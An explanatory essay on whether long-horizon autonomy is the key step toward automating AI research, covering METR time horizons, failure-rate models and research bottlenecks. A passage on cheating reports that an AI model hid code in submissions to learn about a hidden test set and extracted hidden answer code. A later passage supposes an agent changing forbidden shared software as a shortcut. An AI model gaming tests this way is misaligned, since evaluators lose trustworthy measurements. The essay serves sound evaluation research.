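# The argument that long-horizon autonomy is the key step toward automating AI research

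## What AI research consists of and what a binding constraint is

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their AI systems to help build the next ones. Many people who expect these systems to take over the work completely think the main ability still missing is long-horizon autonomy, the ability to do a task well without human help when it would take a skilled person days or longer. In their view, AI systems already write code and run short experiments well, and what they mainly lack is the coherence to keep a goal, a plan and the lessons so far consistent throughout a long piece of work. Some critics think the obstacle is instead a lack of research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and at interpreting the results. Others point to the computing power that experiments use, the capacity for new ideas, or the amount of experience a system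 needs before it can work in unfamiliar software.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) begins with his remark and reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They broadly agreed that such an explosion is possible but differed widely on how likely it is. Some observers see the present use of AI in research as the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Others compare this use to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

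### One project through six phases

Toner and colleagues found little published data on what AI researchers actually do. O\*NET, the database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation, is too coarse to help. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". The research institute Epoch AI provides a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which sorts over sixty tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI then used the same phases in *Research acceleration* (2026) to classify how its researchers use AI.

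A hypothetical but typical project shows what each phase involves. A team at an AI company suspects it could improve its optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of training examples. A better optimiser might let a model reach the same quality with less computation.

The team has more ideas than it can test and only a fixed share of the company's chips. Someone has to decide to give several weeks of that share to the optimiser rather than to a rival idea about training data. This is the *decide* phase, which also covers whether to continue existing projects.

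In the *design* phase, the team turns the hunch into an experiment. They plan to train models of three sizes, once with the old rule and once with the new, and compare their loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its data) at equal computation. A careful designer also plans time to tune the old rule, because a new method easily beats a poorly tuned one.

*Build* means writing the new rule into the company's training software, making it work when a model is spread over many chips, and preparing the scripts to test the results. The training runs start next, and on the second night one model's loss shoots up. Someone has to find out whether the new rule or a faulty chip caused it, fix the fault and restart from the last saved copy. Epoch AI's *run* phase covers this kind of monitoring, as well as maintaining the hardware and the systems that serve users.

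The team then has to *analyse* the results. The new rule saves 8% of the computation on the smallest model, 5% on the middle one and 1% on the largest. The advantage may fade as models grow, which would make the rule useless for the company's main product, or the 1% figure may be noise. More runs from different random starting points would help settle the matter, but they would take up chip time.

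To *communicate* is to write all this up and present it to the people responsible for the core training run, which produces the company's next model. If they ask for a larger test, the project returns to the decide phase. OpenAI says the goal of the whole process is to get an improvement into the core training run, and that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop.

Many writers group the six phases into two kinds of work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. It classes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next as research. Toner and colleagues draw nearly the same line between research engineers and research scientists, but they put analysis on both sides of it. They count interpreting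 unexpected results as scientists' work, but assign analysing results to engineers when they sort a list of six research activities between the two roles. Both choices seem reasonable in the optimiser project, where computing the 8%, 5% and 1% figures is engineering but deciding what the decline means takes a scientist's judgement.

Epoch AI concedes that the list is limited because it describes how people do research now. AI systems may not need to write memos to one another, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble any human workflow.

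### Agents, harnesses and verifiable tasks

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It outputs an action, such as editing a file or launching a program, receives the result, and repeats until the task ends. The harness is the software that runs this loop and gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Some harnesses let one agent start and supervise others. Any test result therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

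A task is verifiable if a program can easily check whether it has been done successfully. For example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A program can score the result by timing the code and running the checks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology by a team centred at Princeton, contrasts such tasks with open-ended research, where success is often unclear for a long time and researchers have to backtrack or try unconventional approaches.

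Both kinds occur within the optimiser project. A program can check whether the new code gives the same numbers on one chip as on a hundred. The question of whether the saving holds in the company's largest model also has a definite answer, but the only sure check is a full-scale training run, which costs far too much to be a routine test.

This difference affects most of the evidence about AI research. Toner and colleagues observe that evaluations drastically under-represent "messy" tasks, those with vague specifications, a lot of context or hard-to-measure success, because clean tasks are easier to specify and score. Epoch AI similarly criticises the benchmarks behind the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled human would need. It contrasts fine-tuning a small language model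 with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Rising scores on verifiable tasks are therefore good evidence about the build phase but much weaker evidence about the decide phase.

### What people mean by "automated"

Epoch AI rates how automated each task is on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Public debate tends to use a few named milestones instead of a detailed scale.

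The least demanding form of automated AI research is a system that writes, tests and debugs the software for experiments, while people choose the experiments and interpret them. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, places "superhuman coders" before the stage at which AI research as a whole is automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can already automate a very large share of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but found it unclear how much of research it can automate. He relied largely on benchmark scores, whose individual flaws he acknowledges.

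OpenAI's "research intern" is a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, set the deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the deadline by its own measurements. The optimiser team could tell such a system to implement a particular rule, run six specified comparisons and plot the losses. An instruction to find some way of making training cheaper would fall outside the definition. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a company can claim the milestone while its agents fail often. A November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, put unaided success at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

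OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has described this as a system of many agents that can independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and economics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He still wants people "in charge and setting the goals", and OpenAI's September post also puts the automated researcher under human supervision. Under this description, agents would do most of the work in all six phases, and people would make the largest choices in the decide phase.

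Fully automated research would remove that last human role. Clark defines the milestone as an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and he gives it a probability of at least 60% by the end of 2028. He expects a demonstration on a smaller model first, because the most advanced models cost far more and depend on the work of many people. Toner and colleagues use "full automation" for an AI research process that AI systems drive entirely. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for this end point, which has not been reached. OpenAI uses the phrase for any process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI, which is already happening.

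### Binding constraints

The binding constraint on AI research is the input or ability whose improvement would now raise research output most, with the others held fixed. Let research output be R = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where the x's are inputs such as engineering labour, chips and the quality of researchers' judgement. The binding constraint is the xᵢ with the largest value of (∂F/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ/F), the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Judgement can't be counted in units as chips can, so any claim that it matters more than chips rests on a rough comparison.

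The definition includes the word "now" because the constraint moves. Suppose the optimiser project takes ten weeks: half a week to decide, one to design, four to build, three to run, one to analyse and half a week to communicate. If agents do the building ten times as fast, building takes 0.4 weeks and the whole project takes 6.4, so it finishes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant building would leave six weeks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, generalises this. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Building was the largest item before the change, and so the best place to look for gains. Afterwards it takes 6% of the time and running takes 47%, so speeding up experiments would save far more time than speeding up building further.

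Anthropic says it has seen this effect. As Claude writes more of the company's code, human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

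The ten-week calculation simplifies by assuming that the team does the same project as before, only faster. When building takes almost no time, a team may build five versions of the optimiser where it once built one, and so need more chips and more analysis. For the same reason, the share of working hours automated can be a misleading measure of automation's effect. One participant in the 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* cautioned that the effect might be much greater or much less than that share would imply.

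People who disagree about "the bottleneck" are often answering different questions. One question is what stops agents from doing the engineering. For example, an agent might write a new optimiser rule correctly but break an unwritten convention in the company's training software for saving a half-trained model. The run would then crash on restart, and the agent might spend two days repairing the wrong file. More chips or better judgement about which experiments to run would not help. The agent would need to learn an unfamiliar codebase faster, or to keep track of which repairs had already failed over the two days.

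Agents that have mastered the code could still lack the research taste needed to do the whole research job. They might build and run the project without help, but then dismiss the 1% saving on the largest model as noise and recommend the new rule for the core training run. An experienced researcher who saw savings of 8%, 5% and 1% would have suspected that the saving shrinks as models grow, and asked for one larger test. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude describes a similar weakness. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps persist in its judgement about which goals to choose.

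Finally, suppose the agents have that judgement too and do all of the research. The company runs a thousand copies, which together propose a thousand sound experiments a week, but it has only enough chips to run twenty. Another thousand copies would only slightly improve the choice of those twenty, while twice the chips would allow forty. The constraint is now experiment compute, the computing power available for research runs. Anthropic uses "binding constraint" in this sense when it acknowledges that the supply of chips and energy, rather than the models themselves, could hold AI progress back.

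In this example the answers are an unfamiliar codebase, taste and compute, but only because the example was constructed that way. A believer in long-horizon autonomy would say that coherence over days is the answer for both engineering and the whole research job. They can also accept that compute sets the pace afterwards, so a compute bottleneck does not by itself refute the argument, though it does weaken any forecast of explosive progress based on it. The argument conflicts directly with the view that an agent could stay coherent for a month and still spend the month on a worthless experiment.

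Such conflicts are hard to settle in advance. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, participants who expected fast progress and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, and an optimist could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. Constraints that do not yet bind are even harder to judge, because a company held back by slow engineering learns little about how quickly it would run out of good ideas or chips.

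## What long-horizon autonomy means and how it is measured

People may call an AI agent "long-horizon" because it completes tasks that would take a person many hours, because it runs for many hours before it stops, or because it stays coherent throughout a long piece of work. The argument for long-horizon autonomy is mostly about coherence, but the best-known evidence for it measures how long tasks take people.

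### Human working time, running time and coherence

An agent can complete hours' worth of human work while running only briefly. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, run and correct it in rounds, and they look fewer things up. Suppose an agent takes four minutes to write a data-conversion script that would take an engineer an hour. The task represents an hour of human work, but the agent needs little coherence to do it, because a script written in one go leaves little to keep track of.

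It is easier for an agent to run for a long time than to complete a long task. An agent that watches a training run and restarts it after each crash could run for a month, but each restart would take a person only a few minutes and has nothing to do with the one before. METR guards against this kind of inflation by counting 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could solve them in parallel. An agent can also run for a long time because it is stuck. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, examined 31 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4 and attributed 12 of them to repeating actions that had already failed.

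Claims about running time therefore need some care. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and build an app like the messaging service Slack. If Claude was still doing useful work in the thirtieth hour, that is some evidence of coherence. But the figure doesn't measure how long engineers would have needed to build the same app.

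Coherence can also occur without the other two. Suppose an agent has twenty minutes to make the new optimiser rule work across a hundred chips. It takes three hundred short steps, follows its instructions, keeps an accurate list of the repairs it has tried and never repeats one. It fails because it does not understand how the chips exchange data. The agent is coherent, but it runs for only twenty minutes and completes no task of any length.

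A time horizon can therefore rise for reasons mostly unrelated to coherence. A model that reasons better at each step will complete longer tasks even if its memory and planning stay the same. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth they measured to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. Adapting to mistakes is close to what proponents of long-horizon autonomy mean by coherence, while logical reasoning is a more general ability. METR's method combines all of these in one number.

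### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. The 2025 paper used 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person about a second. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty by rewriting its core for graphics chips.

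METR then hires skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, METR rates the task at four hours. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks with no usable human times, they relied on researchers' estimates.

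The agents attempt each task about eight times in the original paper and six in METR's later practice. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On a group of machine-learning tasks rated at eight hours, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

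The last step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. METR uses a logistic regression, which amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers that the fit chooses for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

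For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 95% chance of completing a four-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The calculation doesn't use the time GPT-5 itself spent on a task.

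### Current figures and their uncertainty

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes by early 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the chart's doubling time as four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days.

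These recent figures are far less precise than the older ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has many fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR has to bracket a model between tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few to set an upper limit.

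The estimate for Mythos Preview includes the words "at least" because of the same difficulty. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for that model, so the chart could not show whether the model's true horizon was 20 hours or 60.

The human times add a separate source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in three hours and four others give up after six, the task still counts as three hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon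 of 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours, even before considering the shortage of long tasks.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Kwa and colleagues had expected this, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope nearly unchanged. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend care most about the slope. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

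The method also assumes that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. A constant doubling time can hide such differences.

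Cheating has also become a problem for measuring horizons. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon changes depending on whether testers count such attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. METR concluded that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It also thinks the harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate does not measure the model's tendencies alone.

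### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that an outsider can do them from the written instructions. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two days. Someone who already knew the codebase would often need much less time. The tasks also involve no manager to consult, no colleagues to coordinate with and no customer who changes the requirements halfway through.

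Such things make up a large part of long projects, as Lee points out. In a workplace, the goal may change during the work, it may be unclear which task needs doing, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. These conditions probably matter more as tasks lengthen. A programmer can fix a bug in an hour without speaking to anyone, but few people work for three months without feedback. It isn't obvious what a three-month horizon would mean for an agent that had only faced tasks that need no feedback. The agent might be able to replace someone who meets a manager every week, or only someone working alone from a complete specification, which few three-month jobs have.

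Kwa and colleagues scored METR's own tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but performance on both groups improved at a similar pace, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. METR later found that agents' performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

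Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work because they are biased towards clean tasks. The best support for this view is OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents succeeded without help on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Together with the company's lower figure for longer tasks, that puts the task length at which its agents succeed half the time at roughly two hours. The comparison with METR's 16 hours is loose, because the models, the tasks and the way of estimating human time all differ, but it suggests that benchmark figures should not be applied directly to research at an AI company.

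METR has begun to change its tests. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It chose five tasks, emphasizing difficult long-horizon work. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

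*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a broader update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite includes open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks can fix the upper end of the chart, but the results on judgement also raise doubt about whether one horizon can describe both coding and work that requires judgement.

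### A constant rate of failure

The time horizon describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, for each hour a task would take a human, an agent has the same chance of making an error that ruins the result, and it succeeds only if it gets through every hour without one.

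If the chance of getting through one hour is q, the chance of getting through t hours is q multiplied by itself t times, or q^t. The 50% horizon T is the length at which this chance has fallen to one half, so q^T = 1/2. Substituting gives

success = 2^(−t/T)

Success thus has a half-life, as radioactive material does. With T = 16 hours, the agent has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour, which is enough to make week-long autonomy unreliable. It would complete a 16-hour task half the time, a 32-hour task a quarter of the time, and a 40-hour task, a normal working week, 2^(−2.5) or about 18% of the time.

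The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% one. Setting 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, which is about 5 hours when T is 16 hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. Earlier AI models also fell short of the prediction. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with a predicted 44 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times.

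Real success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than they would if the failure rate were constant. The table compares Ord's formula with a METR-style curve that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, treating the 16 hours as exact.

| Length of the task in human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
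| 5 hours | 81% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 13% |

The agent does worse than the constant rate predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. The last two rows go well past the range where METR trusts its measurements, so they illustrate the curve's shape and are not estimates.

The likeliest explanation is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at random at a constant rate, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Most of the uniform results were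 therefore due to something about the tasks themselves.

A made-up example shows how this flattens the curve. If half of an agent's tasks suit it and have a half-life of 170 hours, and the other half don't and have a half-life of 4 hours, its overall success rate is 50% at 16 hours and 80% at just under 3 hours, close to the figures for Mythos Preview. On 40-hour tasks it succeeds about 42% of the time, because it completes most of the suitable ones and practically none of the others. The overall horizon of 16 hours doesn't describe its performance on either kind of task.

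GPT-5's results suggest that agents fail long tasks both because small risks of a slip add up over the hours and because some tasks need something the agent lacks. Random slips seem to decide the outcome of perhaps a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon. This weakens the long-horizon argument somewhat, because neither better coherence nor more attempts will help with tasks that need something the agent lacks. If slips were the only cause, an agent that made fewer of them or repaired more of them would master long tasks of every kind.

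The mismatch may partly be an artifact of measurement. METR derives the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a change in performance on very long tasks can shift it. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also falls within the range where Fithian found that length makes little difference to difficulty, which makes it hard to locate the exact point where a curve crosses 80%. A few broken tasks that no agent can pass would also lower the 80% horizon. Still, these effects cannot explain why GPT-5 gave the same result every time on two-thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

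### Catching and repairing errors

Ord's formula treats every serious error as fatal, although people on long projects make mistakes all the time and correct most of them. Suppose an agent learns to catch and repair a share r of the errors that now ruin its work. Only the remaining 1 − r are fatal, and the formula becomes

success = 2^(−(1 − r)t/T)

If T = 16 hours and the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, its success rate on the 40-hour task rises from 18% to 2^(−0.25), or about 84%. Its 50% horizon grows from 16 hours to 160, about a month of work, even though it makes just as many errors. Repairing half of the errors would raise success only to 42%, so most of the gain comes from the last few kinds of error that the agent learns to catch.

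This is a large part of why some people expect horizons to grow quickly. To work for a month, an agent would need to notice and fix most of what goes wrong, but it would not need to become ten times more careful. Transcripts show some progress of this kind. Repeating failed actions accounted for 12 of the 31 failures by GPT-4 that Kwa and colleagues classified, but only 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The two samples do not match exactly, because o1 failed on harder tasks.

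The 84% depends on two assumptions that favour the agent, that repairs take no significant time and that the agent catches errors equally well on every kind of task. If the earlier made-up agent instead repairs nine in ten errors on the tasks that suit it and none on the others, its success at 40 hours rises only from 42% to 49%. An agent that does not understand how chips exchange data is also unlikely to notice that it has handled the exchange wrongly.

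Errors are also easier to catch in some kinds of work than in others. If an agent breaks a program that has good tests, a test fails within minutes, but if it compares its new optimiser with a badly tuned old one, nothing fails and the results look better than they should. The nine-in-ten assumption is plausible for much of the build phase of a research project, but there is much less reason to believe it for the design and analyse phases.

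### What several days of work require

Recovering from errors over several days depends on remembering them. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent's commands, results and notes can fill this window long before a project of several days ends. The harness then has to drop or summarise earlier material, or have the agent write notes to files and look them up later. All of these methods lose information. Suppose an agent traces a jump in the loss to a faulty chip on Monday, but the summary records only "loss problem fixed". If the loss jumps again on the same chip on Thursday, an agent working from the summary may spend a day rewriting an optimiser rule that was not at fault.

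METR regards this dependence on earlier steps as characteristic of long tasks. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The existing suite therefore tests memory to some degree, but an eight-hour task tests it far less than a three-week one would. A larger context window or better notes could improve a model's memory without any gain in its reasoning. That would support the view that long-horizon autonomy is a distinct ability that can advance separately.

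An agent must also decide when to give up on an approach. GPT-4 tended to persist with actions that did not work, whereas half of o1's 32 classified failures came from abandoning the task too early. The right choice depends on what remains to be tried and how much effort it would take. A wrong decision wastes at most an afternoon in an eight-hour task, but it can waste weeks in a month-long project. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle most where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out relevant information themselves, and both conditions are common when an approach is slowly failing. Noticing a dead end overlaps with research taste, so this kind of failure could be evidence of either weak long-horizon autonomy or weak taste.

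Finally, an agent has to keep to its instructions and its budget until the end. If the optimiser team gives an agent 500 hours of chip time and it uses 450 to tune the smallest model, it will not have enough left for the test on the largest model that would show whether the idea works. An agent told on the first day not to touch the shared training software might change it as a shortcut on the fourth, especially if the instruction has dropped out of its context. Capable models do not automatically respect limits, and GPT-5.6 Sol used disallowed methods in METR's tests, which lasted hours. Over several days, an agent has many more opportunities to break a rule, and a person has far more work to check whether it did.

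## The argument, premise by premise

Forecasters care about time horizons because of a larger argument about AI research, and several people have made parts of it. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed rating general AI systems by the length of the tasks on which they beat human experts, and called coherence over time a major bottleneck for language models. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, that models already had most of the raw ability they needed and lacked only a few extra skills for long projects. According to Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants systems that can work indefinitely and coherently, as people do, and speaks of "a whole research lab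 in a data center". Clark's essay of May 2026 gives the fullest account of why such systems could take over AI research.

Together, their statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI research is mostly a long chain of ordinary engineering and experiment steps.
2. Models already do the short steps well.
3. What they lack is the ability to join those steps over days or weeks.
4. That ability is growing along a measurable trend.
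5. Whatever else research requires, agents will either learn it along the way or make up for it with volume.

People can draw a weak, middle or strong conclusion from this. The weak conclusion is that long-horizon autonomy, added to what models can already do, would be enough to automate the engineering in AI research. The middle conclusion is that it is the main capability still missing for automating the whole research job. The strong conclusion is that it would be enough to automate the whole job, including choosing what to study.

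The weak conclusion needs the least support, because agents that could stay on track through long tasks could take over the programming even if all good research began with a flash of insight. The middle conclusion holds only if agents' main limitation is their inability to join steps together. The strong conclusion also requires that agents either acquire judgement and originality or can do research without them.

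Pachocki wants people to keep setting the goals, so his plan does not depend on the strong conclusion. Aschenbrenner comes closest to that conclusion because he expects automated AI engineers to solve the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything else. Clark is confident about the engineering and thinks the rest is more likely than not to follow by the end of 2028.

### Research as perspiration

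Clark quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and thinks it fits AI research. In his account, researchers take a system that works, give it more data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Much of the remaining work is rerunning known experiments with different settings, some of which software can choose by itself. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), come only occasionally.

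Aschenbrenner points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that even some of the biggest breakthroughs were simple. One added a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). Another corrected an error in the accepted estimate of how much data a model of a given size should be trained on.

But a change that is easy to make can be hard to find. The hard part of adding "+ x" was suspecting that it would help when thousands of equally short changes would not. The mistaken estimate about data went uncorrected for about two years while well-funded companies used it to train large models, so a great deal of competent engineering did not expose the error.

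Edison's percentages also affect how much agents could speed up research. By Amdahl's law, if agents did 99% of the work instantly, research could go at most 100 times as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 70%, a figure Aschenbrenner uses as an illustration, it is 3.3 times. The hypothetical optimiser team spent two and a half of its ten weeks on deciding, designing and analysing, which would cap the speedup at four times. An argument for very fast progress depends on a share close to 99%, which Clark offers as a saying and not as a measurement.

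Clark replies that even fairly uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights of their own. This is plausible, since scaling models up and fixing what breaks has improved them for years. It is also a concession, because progress at that slower pace may not be explosive.

### How well models do the short steps

Clark's evidence that models can do the steps comes mostly from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model, and the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Clark adds that many of an AI researcher's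 tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a few hours, which puts them within the time horizon of current models.

These results are real but narrower than the premise. CORE-Bench gives the agent the paper's own code, and the agent has to install it, run it and find the answers in the output. PostTrainBench, a harder test that Clark also cites, has agents fine-tune small open models and compares the results with versions made by the companies' own researchers. The best agents scored between 25% and 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for the researchers. Agents may also need help with tasks that fall within their time horizon. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

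The premise also conflates short steps with easy ones. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who said he could already predict the results. Each prediction took moments but drew on years of experiments. A commenter on Ngo's post made a similar point about the physicist Edward Witten, who can answer questions about string theory in a second because of intuitions he built over many years.

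A model could therefore be excellent at the short steps of building and running an experiment but poor at those involved in choosing one. Joining these steps would produce a long project that is weak at the points that matter most. Ngo doubted that questions like Witten's were central, because a critic has to pick them out specially, and models have also absorbed intuitions that nobody wrote down. That seems a fair answer about general intelligence, but it is a weaker one about research, where a project consists largely of specialised questions that nobody has yet answered in public.

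### Joining the steps over days

Aschenbrenner argued that a scientist who could think about a hard problem for only five minutes would never make a breakthrough, however clever their thinking. He measured a model's thinking in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in a working week. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently, the equivalent of a few minutes, before it went wrong or got stuck.

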